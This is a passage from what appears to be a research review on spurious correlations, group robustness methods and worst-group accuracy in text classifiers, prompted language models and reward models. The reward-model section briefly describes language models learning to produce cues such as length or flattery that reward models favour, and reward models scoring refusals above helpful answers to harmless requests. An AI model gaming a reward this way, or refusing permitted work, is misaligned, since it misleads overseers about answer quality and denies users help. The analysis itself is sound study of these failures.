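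Jo and colleagues extend Group DRO to guard against changes inside groups. Before each update, their method shifts an example's internal representation in the direction that raises the loss, up to a distance of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the size of the group. The maximum shift for a group of 100 examples is ten times that for a group of 10,000. Worst-group accuracy on the altered celebrity photographs rose to 72.1%, still 18 points below the method's score on the original ones. They tested only images and left text to future work because it rarely comes with labels for such finer features.

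### From negation to word overlap

*AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer between two cues in MultiNLI, negation and word overlap. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, with Group DRO on the negation groups and also measured its accuracy on a word-overlap group. They counted a pair as overlapping if more than 90% of the distinct words in the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. Such overlap often goes with entailment. They name each group after its correlation and define a worst group as one where the correlation fails, so the word-overlap group presumably consists of overlapping pairs whose premise does not entail the hypothesis.

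Accuracy on the worst negation group rose from 75.8% with ordinary training to 84.2%, while accuracy on the overlap group fell from 45.5% to 43.1%. The drop is weak evidence of harm, because there were three runs and they differed by about a point. It is much better evidence that the eight-point gain on the negation group did not extend to the overlap group.

In image classification, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing a model's use of one shortcut even increased its reliance on others. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses a simple linear model to explain how this can happen. Each feature has a salience, meaning the weight of evidence it contributes. The model adds the saliences of the features that point to the correct label, subtracts the saliences of those that point away from it, and is right if the total is positive.

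In an invented case, the real feature has a salience of 1, a known cue has 4 and a hidden cue has 2. The real feature always points to the correct label. The table shows the total for each kind of example before and after a remedy that makes the model ignore the known cue.

| Known cue | Hidden cue | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with label | Agrees with label | 7, right | 3, right |
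| Agrees with label | Misleads | 3, right | −1, wrong |
| Misleads | Agrees with label | −1, wrong | 3, right |
| Misleads | Misleads | −5, wrong | −1, wrong |

A benchmark that defines groups only by the known cue would show a large gain. The hidden cue usually agrees with the label in data like the training set, so most examples with a misleading known cue fall in the third row, where predictions change from wrong to right. Predictions in the second row change from right to wrong, but nobody would see this without groups defined by the hidden cue.

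Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy over all combinations of cues. But the model starts misclassifying a group it had classified correctly whenever the removed cue agreed with the label in that group and the group's earlier total was no larger than the cue's salience. The model classifies every group correctly once the real feature's salience exceeds that of all remaining cues combined. If the real feature had a salience of 3, removing the known cue would have been enough. Teaching a model more about the task can therefore protect it from undiscovered cues.

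Deep networks followed this pattern in tests on images. Alavi added eight artificial cues, such as a coloured border, to photographs of cats and dogs and trained a network to ignore four of them. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four cues were misleading. It fell significantly on 11 of the 15 such groups and rose on none. The real feature was deliberately weak in this test. In another test, on bird photographs, the real feature was stronger and the two cues were the background and a watermark. Training the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy on examples with a misleading watermark only from 97.3% to 93.5%, and raised accuracy on the worst group over all combinations from 66.5% to 93.4%.

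The same paper reports one small result for text. Models were trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, whose sentence pairs mislead models that rely on word overlap and similar patterns. They scored 59.0% after ordinary training and 64.7% after training on twelve kinds of automatic rewrites at once. Training only on the kinds picked by a selection procedure did slightly worse than using all twelve, with scores of 62.3% to 62.8% across three such procedures. In this test, covering many possible cues worked at least as well as trying to identify the right ones.

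### Hidden cues in controlled text tasks

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built text datasets with exactly two cues, so that they could correct for one and observe the other. In one task, the model must predict whether a sentence such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" instead of "sickness". The known cue is the word "like" or "love" in place of "hate", and each goes with one label. The hidden cue is whether both sentences begin with the same added phrase.

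They fine-tuned BERT normally and with three corrections for the known cue. One of these, reweighting, gives less weight to examples whose label the known cue predicts. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the hidden cue (50% means the cue had no influence) and the model's accuracy on examples with neither cue.

| Task | Matches hidden cue, ordinary | Matches hidden cue, reweighted | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reweighted |
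|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Statements with "and" and "or" | 63.7% | 90.4% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 72.7% | 100% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| Which list starts with the larger number | 53.4% | 59.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

As intended, reweighting stopped answers from following the known cue in all of these tasks. But answers followed the hidden cue more often, and accuracy without cues did not improve. The shift to the hidden cue was largest for the pronouns, which BERT could not resolve at all, and smallest for the number lists, which it had mostly learned.

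Ravichander and colleagues interpret the result as a switch from one cue to another. The linear model allows another interpretation, in which the hidden cue's salience doesn't change. In the invented case, its salience is 2 both before and after the remedy, but it determines none of the answers before and all of them after, because the known cue no longer outweighs it. We can't tell from the match rates which interpretation is right, and someone using the model would see the same errors either way.

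They also built versions of the tasks with only one cue and removed its influence. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 95.5% on the number lists and from 50.3% to 51.6% on the pronouns, which is still about as good as guessing. It fell from 72.1% to 68.4% on synonyms and antonyms. Removing a cue thus helps if the model could learn the task without the cue, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model can't otherwise get from the data.

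These datasets are artificial, with at most two cues and no wrong labels, while real text datasets have more of both. With wrong labels added to the synonym task, reweighting led to more reliance on the hidden cue. With more training data, reweighting became better at suppressing the known cue. A check with DeBERTa-large led to the same conclusions as the experiments with BERT.

### From one identity to another

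Results on CivilComments seem at first to show that gains transfer. Paranjape and colleagues ran Group DRO with groups based on whether a comment mentions Black people, and measured accuracy on toxic comments about three identities. The table also includes training with the two labels as groups, which uses no identity information.

| Test comments | ERM | Group DRO, one identity | Group DRO, labels only |
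|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Black | 58.3% | 71.7% | 88.7% |
| Toxic, LGBTQ | 53.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Toxic, other religions | 53.1% | 82.1% | 84.4% |
| All comments | 92.9% | 82.0% | 88.0% |

Paranjape and colleagues attribute the transfer to overlap, since one comment can mention several identities. But if overlap were the cause, the identity used in training should have gained the most, and it gained 13 points while the two unused identities gained about 30. The cause may be simpler. All three groups consist of toxic comments, which are rare, so any training that makes the model answer "toxic" more readily will help with all of them. In the last column, using labels alone raised all three groups by 25 to 31 points, with a smaller loss of overall accuracy.

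The cost shows up in precision, the share of the comments a model calls toxic that really are toxic. The dataset has about 0.13 toxic comments for each harmless one, or 115 in 1,000. Suppose the two models recognise toxic comments in general about as often as in these three groups, roughly 55% of the time with ERM and 80% with one-identity Group DRO. The overall accuracies then imply these counts per 1,000 comments:

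| Training | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63 | 19 | 77% |
| Group DRO, one identity | 92 | 157 | 37% |

A moderator who reads every flagged comment would have three times as many to read and would find 29 more toxic ones. Worst-group accuracy barely reflects this extra reading, because each group contains only toxic or only harmless comments. Flagging 157 of 885 harmless comments still leaves 82% accuracy on that label, which is higher than the accuracy on toxic comments.

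Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off across the many models they trained. On the datasets they plot, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their least precise label, and the relation was nearly linear. Adjusted accuracy, which averages the groups equally, rose with worst-group accuracy. It too is based only on accuracies measured within a single label, so reporting it as well would not reveal the false alarms.

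### Training groups that differ from the tested groups

Transfer can fail even when training uses the right attribute, if the training groups mix the examples that follow a correlation with those that break it. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. With 200 examples in each, the counts are:

| Training group | Attribute absent, label 0 | Attribute absent, label 1 | Attribute present, label 0 | Attribute present, label 1 |
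|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Second | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Group DRO can only choose a weight $w$ for the first group and $1-w$ for the second. The share of label 1 is then

$$P(1 \mid \text{present}) = w + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{w}{2}, \qquad P(1 \mid \text{absent}) = \tfrac{w}{2}.$$

The difference is one half regardless of the weight. Training can weaken the link between the attribute's presence and label 1 only by increasing the second group's weight, which strengthens the link between the attribute's absence and label 0 by the same amount.

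Merging the negation groups of MultiNLI in this way removed all of Group DRO's advantage. Zhou and colleagues found the same when they grouped the tweets labelled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal by inferred dialect alone, as a developer might well do. Most of the African American English tweets are labelled "abusive", so giving that whole group more weight also reinforces the association between the dialect and the label. Zhou and colleagues then tried eight groups made by clustering the texts automatically. The table gives worst-group accuracy, always measured on the groups defined by both attribute and label.

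| Training groups | ERM | Group DRO | Group-conditional DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, dialect and label | 34.3% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Tweets, dialect only | 34.3% | 35.2% | 48.4% |
| Tweets, automatic clusters | 34.3% | 32.8% | 45.1% |
| MultiNLI, merged groups | 70.8% | 69.7% | 75.3% |

Group-conditional DRO is the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose. It weights each group, as Group DRO does, and also weights the examples inside the group. About once per pass over the data, it sorts each group's examples by loss and raises the weight of those at the top. The share of a group that it raises is

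$$\frac{(N - n_g)\,\beta}{N - n_g\,\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $n_g$ the size of the group and $\beta$ a setting (not a group share here), equal to 0.2 for MultiNLI. Larger groups get a smaller share. For the 191,341 pairs without negation it is 1.8%. For the merged group of 10,363 pairs that are nearly all contradictions with "no" or "never", it is 19%, or almost 2,000 pairs, which leaves ample room for the 466 exceptions. In that group, a pair at the top counts about 100 times as much as one below the cutoff.

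The remedy recovers more than half of the accuracy lost to the mismatch on the tweets divided by dialect, and about as much on MultiNLI. But it lowers average accuracy on those tweets from 79.7% to 72.0%, and its worst-group accuracy varies a lot, with a standard deviation of nearly seven points over five runs. Like other methods that favour difficult examples, it may put extra weight on annotation errors. It also still needs exact group labels, because the researchers chose among their trained models by accuracy on the worst of the exact groups in the validation data.

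### Groups learned from the data

AGRO, the method of Paranjape and colleagues, starts with no named groups and trains two networks against each other. The grouper assigns each training example a probability of belonging to each of several groups, and is trained to maximize the worst group's loss. The classifier is trained to minimize that loss, as in Group DRO.

Large networks fit all their training data, which makes hard examples difficult to find, so AGRO splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. The grouper takes as input these predictions, the correct label, and two internal representations of the text, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. It starts from clusters of examples with similar content and similar errors, because a random start can lead it to put every example into one group. In practice, AGRO trains the classifier briefly,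 then the grouper, then the classifier again.

On MultiNLI, AGRO reached 82.3% accuracy on the worst negation group, close to the 84.2% that Group DRO reached using the named groups. AGRO also raised accuracy on the overlap group from 45.5% to 51.8%, so accuracy improved for both cues, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. On CivilComments, AGRO raised accuracy on the three toxic groups by about 13 to 14 points. Training with labels as groups raised it more, but AGRO lowered overall accuracy by only 1.7 points.

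The gains on other datasets are smaller. Paranjape and colleagues tested their MultiNLI model on seven outside tests of inference and report an average relative improvement of 3.0%, or 1.2 percentage points. More than half of the total gain comes from one adversarial dataset, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.9%. On HANS, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 73.1%. This casts some doubt on the gain in the overlap group, because HANS tests for the same weakness with different sentences. A model trained to recognise duplicate questions improved from 38.1% to 41.8% on PAWS, which pairs questions that use the same words in a different order, but that is still worse than guessing between two answers.

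People could partly recognise the learned groups. When shown four members of a group, they picked the fifth from two candidates 70.1% of the time. One MultiNLI group contained neutral pairs with words such as "all" and "only", and another contained contradictions with antonyms. Antonyms often do make two sentences contradict each other, so the grouper can select a difficult group that doesn't reflect a spurious correlation.

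The method may also depend on the named groups. The main text says that the researchers used no group labels for tuning, but the appendix says that they tuned the fraction of groups that receives extra weight using accuracy on the known worst groups. If the appendix is right, part of the gain on negation may come from that tuning.

### Gains under the four types of shift

Yang and colleagues compared training methods across twelve datasets. To find out which part of a network needs correcting, they trained the representation and the final classifier separately, each with or without balanced data. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points.

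| Type of shift | Balanced representation | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

One of the methods Yang and colleagues tested, classifier retraining, keeps the representation from ordinary training and retrains the classifier with every label equally common. Their main setting hides the attributes, so the method balances only the labels, and good results would not by themselves show that balancing the classifier remedies spurious correlation. The next table gives the method's results on the nine datasets without unseen attributes, divided by whether Yang and colleagues list the dataset as having imbalanced labels.

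| Dataset | Imbalanced labels | ERM | Classifier retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Yes | 69.1% | 76.3% | +7.2 |
| CelebA | Yes | 57.6% | 69.6% | +12.0 |
| CXRMultisite | Yes | 50.1% | 61.8% | +11.7 |
| CheXpert | Yes | 41.7% | 74.6% | +32.9 |
| MIMICNotes (hospital notes) | Yes | 80.4% | 83.4% | +3.0 |
| CivilComments | Yes | 63.2% | 67.8% | +4.6 |
| MetaShift | No | 82.1% | 83.1% | +1.0 |
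| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | No | 68.6% | 68.1% | −0.5 |
| MultiNLI | No | 66.4% | 65.4% | −1.0 |

Every sizeable gain is on a dataset with imbalanced labels. MetaShift is the only dataset whose sole listed shift is a spurious correlation, and the gain there was one point. So much of the 8.1-point average gain for spurious correlation probably reflects rare labels in the same datasets. Good results on images of birds, celebrities and X-rays may mainly show that a method can correct for a rare label, and MultiNLI has no rare label.

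### Group labels in the choice of a model

Training with different settings and stopping points produces many candidate models. Choosing among them by their accuracy on the named groups can raise the final score on those groups even if the training itself is no better.

Paranjape and colleagues compared MultiNLI models selected with and without the negation groups. Using the groups for selection raised ERM's accuracy on the worst group from 75.8% to 78.0%. For GEORGE, a method that clusters a model's internal representations to form groups, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 76.0%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a group that nobody has named, because a developer could not have used that group to select a model.

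Yang and colleagues suggest a simple substitute, picking the model with the best accuracy on its worst label. Across six datasets, choosing the stopping point this way gave worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when picking by overall accuracy. The advantage was again larger where the labels were imbalanced. It was 30 points on CheXpert and 10 on CivilComments, but less than half a point on MetaShift, where both labels are about equally common. MultiNLI was not among the six, but its labels are balanced, so there is little reason to expect much help there.

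### When to expect transfer, and how to test it

A gain on the named groups should extend to an unnamed group if the same correction would help both. The clearest case is correcting for a rare label, which helps every group with that label, including groups not identified in training. Gains are also likely to extend when a method teaches the model more about the task itself, because the features it learns can then outweigh more of the remaining spurious cues. Pre-training on more varied data may work this way. Yang and colleagues found that larger pre-training datasets consistently improved worst-group performance on images. There is no such reason to expect a gain when the new group depends on a different cue, as with negation and word overlap, or when its texts contain vocabulary the model has not learned.

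The direct test is to keep some groups out of both training and model selection. On MultiNLI, researchers could mark each pair for negation, word overlap and hypothesis length, give a method only the negation groups, and use those same groups to select the model. They would report accuracy for all eight combinations of the three attributes within each label. Alavi also recommends reporting every combination, because a table with one row per cue can leave out a group that has lost the support of a helpful cue.

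On CivilComments, the same design would train with annotations for one identity and test on the other seven, scoring toxic and harmless comments separately and reporting precision. It would also need a control that balances only the toxicity labels. If the control does as well on the other seven identities, the annotations for the first identity contributed nothing to the transfer.

Changes inside groups need a separate test. MultiNLI's sentences come from several genres, so researchers could remove one genre from all the training groups and test the smallest groups only on that genre. If they removed it only from the smallest groups, its absence there could become a cue for the label, which is the same problem as with the men in glasses.

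## Do the findings hold for large language models and reward models?

Nearly all the results so far come from models such as BERT, which researchers fine-tuned on many thousands of labelled examples from a known dataset. Developers now often skip fine-tuning. They describe the task to a large language model in a prompt, sometimes with a few examples, and use the model's answer as the label. Only a few studies have measured group accuracy for prompted models. They found that accuracy still differs widely between groups, but that these models don't always fail on the same groups as BERT.

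### Group shift without a known training mixture

For a prompted model, outsiders usually don't know a group's share of the training data, $\alpha_g$, and it may be undefined. Most pre-training text has no toxicity or inference labels, so nobody could count the "toxic comments that mention Islam" in it. Without $\alpha_g$, a researcher can't calculate the weights $\beta_g/\alpha_g$ for reweighting, or tell whether a group was rare in training, absent from it or tied to one label. Researchers can still measure worst-group accuracy, which requires only a test set divided into groups, but a low value is even harder to explain than it was for BERT.

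A cue can enter such a model at several stages, including pre-training. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that language models were more likely to predict "entailment" when they classified the hypothesis as true on its own, regardless of the premise. True hypotheses might just be entailed more often, so the researchers replaced each premise with a random one, which meant "entailment" was always wrong. The models still predicted it more often for hypotheses they had classified as true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this to classifiers that predict labels from the hypothesis alone. The effect is similar, but the source here is facts in the pre-training text rather than crowdworkers' habits, so balancing an inference dataset would not remove it.

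Fine-tuning can make a model rely on new cues or rely more on ones it already uses. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that when a premise entails a hypothesis, the hypothesis tends to use the more common predicate (usually a verb). Large language models did poorly on pairs that break this pattern, and fine-tuning on inference data made them rely on it more. Word frequency is still some evidence of entailment, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones and a specific statement often entails a general one.

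The examples in a prompt are a third source. If a prompt contains eight comments, and only the four toxic ones mention religion, the prompt amounts to a tiny training set with a perfect spurious correlation. The developer can at least count and balance these examples.

### Better pre-training at the same size

Stronger models could plausibly stop relying on cues because they understand the task better. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviewed comparisons in which the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa consistently generalised better than the smaller versions, though most of the models it reviewed had under a billion parameters. Stronger models might instead move on to subtler cues, because they can combine many weak patterns that a small model would miss.

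A comparison in *UNMASK* partly supports both. BERT and RoBERTa are about the same size, but RoBERTa was pre-trained more thoroughly. In the hardest pairs of HANS, the test for reliance on word overlap, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge".

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
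| HANS, all pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| HANS, not entailed, words rearranged | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| HANS, not entailed, hypothesis is an unbroken string from the premise | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| HANS, not entailed, hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| MultiNLI, worst negation group | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 59.0% | 55.7% |

BERT answered "entailment" for nearly every HANS pair, so its 52.4% accuracy is close to chance. RoBERTa mostly overcame the simplest form of the cue, but it was still wrong on most pairs whose hypothesis was an intact piece of the premise. RoBERTa's nine-point lead on the negation groups is less certain, because results on the small worst group varied by four to five points between runs.

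There was also less for debiasing to correct in the stronger model. The best method raised HANS accuracy by 12.6 points for BERT and 4.1 points for RoBERTa. Gains measured on BERT may therefore overstate how much the same method would help a newer model.

On CivilComments, RoBERTa did 3.3 points worse than BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pre-training goes with a deeper association between identity and toxicity, but their own edits don't support this. Removing the seven cues related to identity and discrimination lowered RoBERTa's probability of toxicity by almost the same amount as BERT's, and usually by slightly less.

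A simpler explanation is that RoBERTa labeled comments "toxic" less often, which would lower its accuracy on the worst groups because those groups, under ordinary training, consist of toxic comments. After the researchers retrained the last layer of each model on balanced groups, the difference disappeared, with RoBERTa at 72.1% and BERT at 71.8%. The comparison therefore shows that better pre-training does not always raise worst-group accuracy, but it is weak evidence that RoBERTa had learned more prejudice.

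### What changes with size

*FLUKE* (2025) compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems. It made various edits to the problems and measured each model's unrobustness, which is higher when the edits damage its answers more.

| Edit | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Punctuation | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Length | 8% | 2% | 2% |
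| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |

Most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and it was much larger for spelling and length than for negation. Negating a sentence may make a problem harder, so the last row does not establish that the models relied on a cue. It does show that a model can become robust to surface changes to a text while still having trouble with a word that changes the text's meaning.

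Large language models often give negation too little weight, which is the opposite of the problem MultiNLI was meant to reveal. BERT gave "never" too much weight and labelled neutral pairs as contradictions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. An example is answering "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. Their test used questions instead of sentence pairs. If the same happened in natural language inference, the worst group could be contradictions that depend on a negation word, and a remedy that further weakened the influence of negation would do harm.

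*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix, as in "improbable", or as a separate "not". A test based on a list of four negation words would not detect this difference.

More reasoning before an answer does not reliably help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a task in which models estimate students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini made larger errors as their attention shifted from hours of study to less relevant features such as sleep and stress, while Qwen3-32B improved. The task uses tables of habits instead of natural text, so it is only indirect evidence about text classification.

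*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) also tested cues that enter late in training. It planted a spurious pattern in data for an instruction-following task, then trained Llama models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the level of the pattern rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 35.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model. These drops are small, and the order of the model sizes was different under other training methods, but the results give no sign that the larger model was protected.

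### Word counts that predict benchmark answers

A benchmark for large models can contain the same kind of clues as SNLI. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, moral judgement and spatial reasoning. They trained simple classifiers on features such as counts of single words and word pairs, which should not be enough to solve any of these tasks. To compare benchmarks with different numbers of answers, they used Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1:

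$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

With two possible answers, chance accuracy is 50%, so a kappa of 0.2 means an accuracy of 60%, and a kappa of 0.6 means 80%. The classifiers scored above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and above 0.6 on two of them, a test on corporate lobbying and an inference test about space.

This shows that the clues exist, but language models may not use them. The classifiers learned the clues from labelled examples of each benchmark, whereas a prompted model could learn them only from leaked test questions, similar fine-tuning data, or examples in the prompt.

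Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore divided each test set into questions the word-count classifier got right and questions it got wrong, and compared the accuracy of 44 language models on the two parts. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions the classifier got right. After correction for testing eleven model families, the p-values for these four were between 0.059 and 0.089, so none reached the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

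The questions that the classifier got right might also be easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt this, because only some model families showed the pattern. That argument is weak, because most of the other families had just two models, many of them tested on only five benchmarks. The pattern could also arise if the classifier and the language model favour the same answer. A classifier will be right most often on questions with the most common answer, so a language model that favours that answer will do better on those questions without using any words in them.

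Language models also scored about as well on the benchmarks that word counts could not solve as on the ones they could. If the models relied heavily on these clues, we might expect their scores to differ between the two groups, although the benchmarks also vary in difficulty for other reasons. The study gives good reason to distrust some benchmark scores, but it doesn't show how the models reached them.

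### Group accuracy of prompted models

The most detailed group results come from Marchenko and Somov, who ran Google's Gemma 3 12B on three tasks, with equal numbers of each label in every group. They report balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally. Among eight identity groups in CivilComments, accuracy was lowest on comments that mention white people, at 66.5%. On MultiNLI, the model only had to decide whether a pair was a contradiction, and among ten genres its accuracy was lowest on short pieces about language for general readers, at 83.8%. On the toxicity task, which covered six languages, accuracy was lowest in Amharic, at 72.1%.

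With each label scored separately, the lowest accuracy on CivilComments was 53.0%, for harmless comments that mention Black people. The fine-tuned models, by contrast, failed most on toxic comments. This difference makes sense because a fine-tuned model learns from its training data that toxic comments are rare, while how often a prompted model answers "toxic" depends on its earlier training and on the prompt. An automatic search for better prompts found one that changed the results for comments that mention Black people as follows.

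| Prompt | Harmless comments, accuracy | Toxic comments, accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0% | 82.4% | 67.7% |
| Found by search | 75% | 60.8% | 67.9% |

The new prompt raised accuracy by 22 points in the worst group and lowered it by almost as much on toxic comments about the same people. It made the model less likely to call comments toxic, but no better at distinguishing toxic comments from non-toxic ones. Across 36 prompts, the more often the model answered "toxic", the lower its worst accuracy on any combination of group and label tended to be (rank correlation −0.90). As with BERT, a gain in worst-group accuracy can come almost entirely from a change of threshold.

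Attribute imbalance could explain why Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B all did worst on Amharic, which is surely rare in pre-training data. All three models' scores also put the six languages in the same order. But the amount of pre-training text can't easily explain why Gemma scored only 77.7% on German, compared with 97.2% on Russian and 92.1% on English. The comments in each language may differ in difficulty, and their annotators may have applied different rules.

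Four prompts significantly improved Gemma's accuracy on its initially worst group, by 3.2 to 6.1 points. On GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, the same prompts either left accuracy on that group unchanged or lowered it by up to 4.2 points. A prompt that makes one model more robust therefore needs to be retested when a developer switches to another model.

Studies of other toxicity datasets also found large differences between groups:

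- *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports accuracies from 41% to 100%, depending on the target of the comment. Small groups may account for some of the extremes. The test data also include text written by GPT-3, on which accuracy was 20% higher, so a group with more of this text would look easier.
- *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that no model was best for every identity. Its own fine-tuned Llama model had the highest average accuracy, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini did better on comments about Black and Latino people. The choice of annotators mattered as well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.3% without fine-tuning, 72.3% after training on labels from people outside the targeted group, and 74.9% after training on combined labels.

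A model can have a small gap between groups and still classify comments badly. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses the answers of 56 older language models to 2,000 CivilComments questions, half about comments that mention Black people and half about comments that mention white people. For OPT-66B, an early open model from Meta, the share of comments called toxic differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the two groups. But its accuracy was 29.5%, and 29.4% of the comments were toxic, which is what one would expect if the model answered "toxic" almost every time.

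None of these group results comes from a model released in 2026. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, as a toxicity detector and found good agreement with human labels (kappa 0.72). That figure covers all posts together, so it could hide a group on which the model does badly. None of these studies includes the negation groups of MultiNLI, so the best-known finding about BERT has no direct counterpart for current models.

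### Cues in the data for reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers according to how much people would like them. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which one is marked as preferred. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the usual approach, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(q, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $q$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

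$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,y_1)}}{e^{r(q,y_1)} + e^{r(q,y_2)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train a language model to write answers with high scores. A cue can do more damage here than in a toxicity classifier, because the language model can learn to produce it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier research found that this training greatly amplified a slight preference for long answers in the data.

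Ravuru and Srivastava searched for such cues in RewardBench2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models favour the better answer. They used only the part of their pipeline that finds patterns in data. The table gives examples from the benchmark's six subsets.

| Subset | Pattern in the answer | More often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase, when the prompt concerns personal information | Chosen | 161 |
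| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates | | |

The odds ratio of 161 is less exact than it looks. To the nearest per cent, 100% of the answers with that pattern in the validation data were chosen, and an odds ratio goes to infinity as the number of exceptions goes to zero. The other figures are easier to interpret. In the Focus subset, people rejected 82% of answers with more than 300 words, and the odds ratio implies that they rejected about 42% of shorter ones.

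The odds ratios describe the benchmark's data. They don't show that a reward model uses the cues, because Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models. A reward model may also have learned from data with quite different patterns. For example, researchers usually worry that reward models favour long answers, because long answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in training data. In RewardBench2, long answers are more often rejected, so a model with that bias would lose accuracy on the benchmark. The direction of the bias can also differ by task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer answers in mathematics.

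Some of the cues are also part of what makes an answer good. A refusal is often the right response to a request for someone's personal information, just as "terrible" is a legitimate sign of a negative film review. In the Ties subset, the pipeline found that answers that named Harry Potter houses were chosen more often. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to annotation noise, but a house name may be the correct answer to a question about the books.

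Attempts to remove a cue from reward models have run into the same problems as with classifiers. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for answer length can redirect training towards other cues, most likely flattery and a confident tone. It also describes an earlier experiment in which balancing the data by length made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

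### Measurements that would settle the question

One could test whether a reward model uses apologies by changing the apology and keeping the rest of the answer the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, rewriting answers to strengthen one feature at a time. It then measures how often a model prefers the rewritten version, and how far the model's preferences differ from those of people who saw the same pairs. The human comparison is essential because an extra explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

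For refusals, the test should include harmful and harmless requests. Each request should have a refusal and a helpful answer, both written with and without an apology. If a reward model relies on apologies, adding one to either answer would raise the model's score more than it raises people's ratings. If the model relies on refusals, it would score them above helpful answers even when the request is harmless and refusing is wrong.

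To test prompted language models, researchers could write new MultiNLI-style pairs that no model has seen, with about 400 for each combination of label and negation. At 80% accuracy, this gives a standard error of two percentage points for each combination. They would run several sizes of one current model family with the same prompts, and edit each pair in two ways. One edit would remove the negation word but keep the meaning, so a model that changes its answer depends on the word itself. The other would remove the negation and change the correct label, so a model that keeps its answer is ignoring the negation. If larger models passed both tests but still failed on pairs with a misleading style or word frequency, that would support the view that models rely on subtler cues as they get larger.

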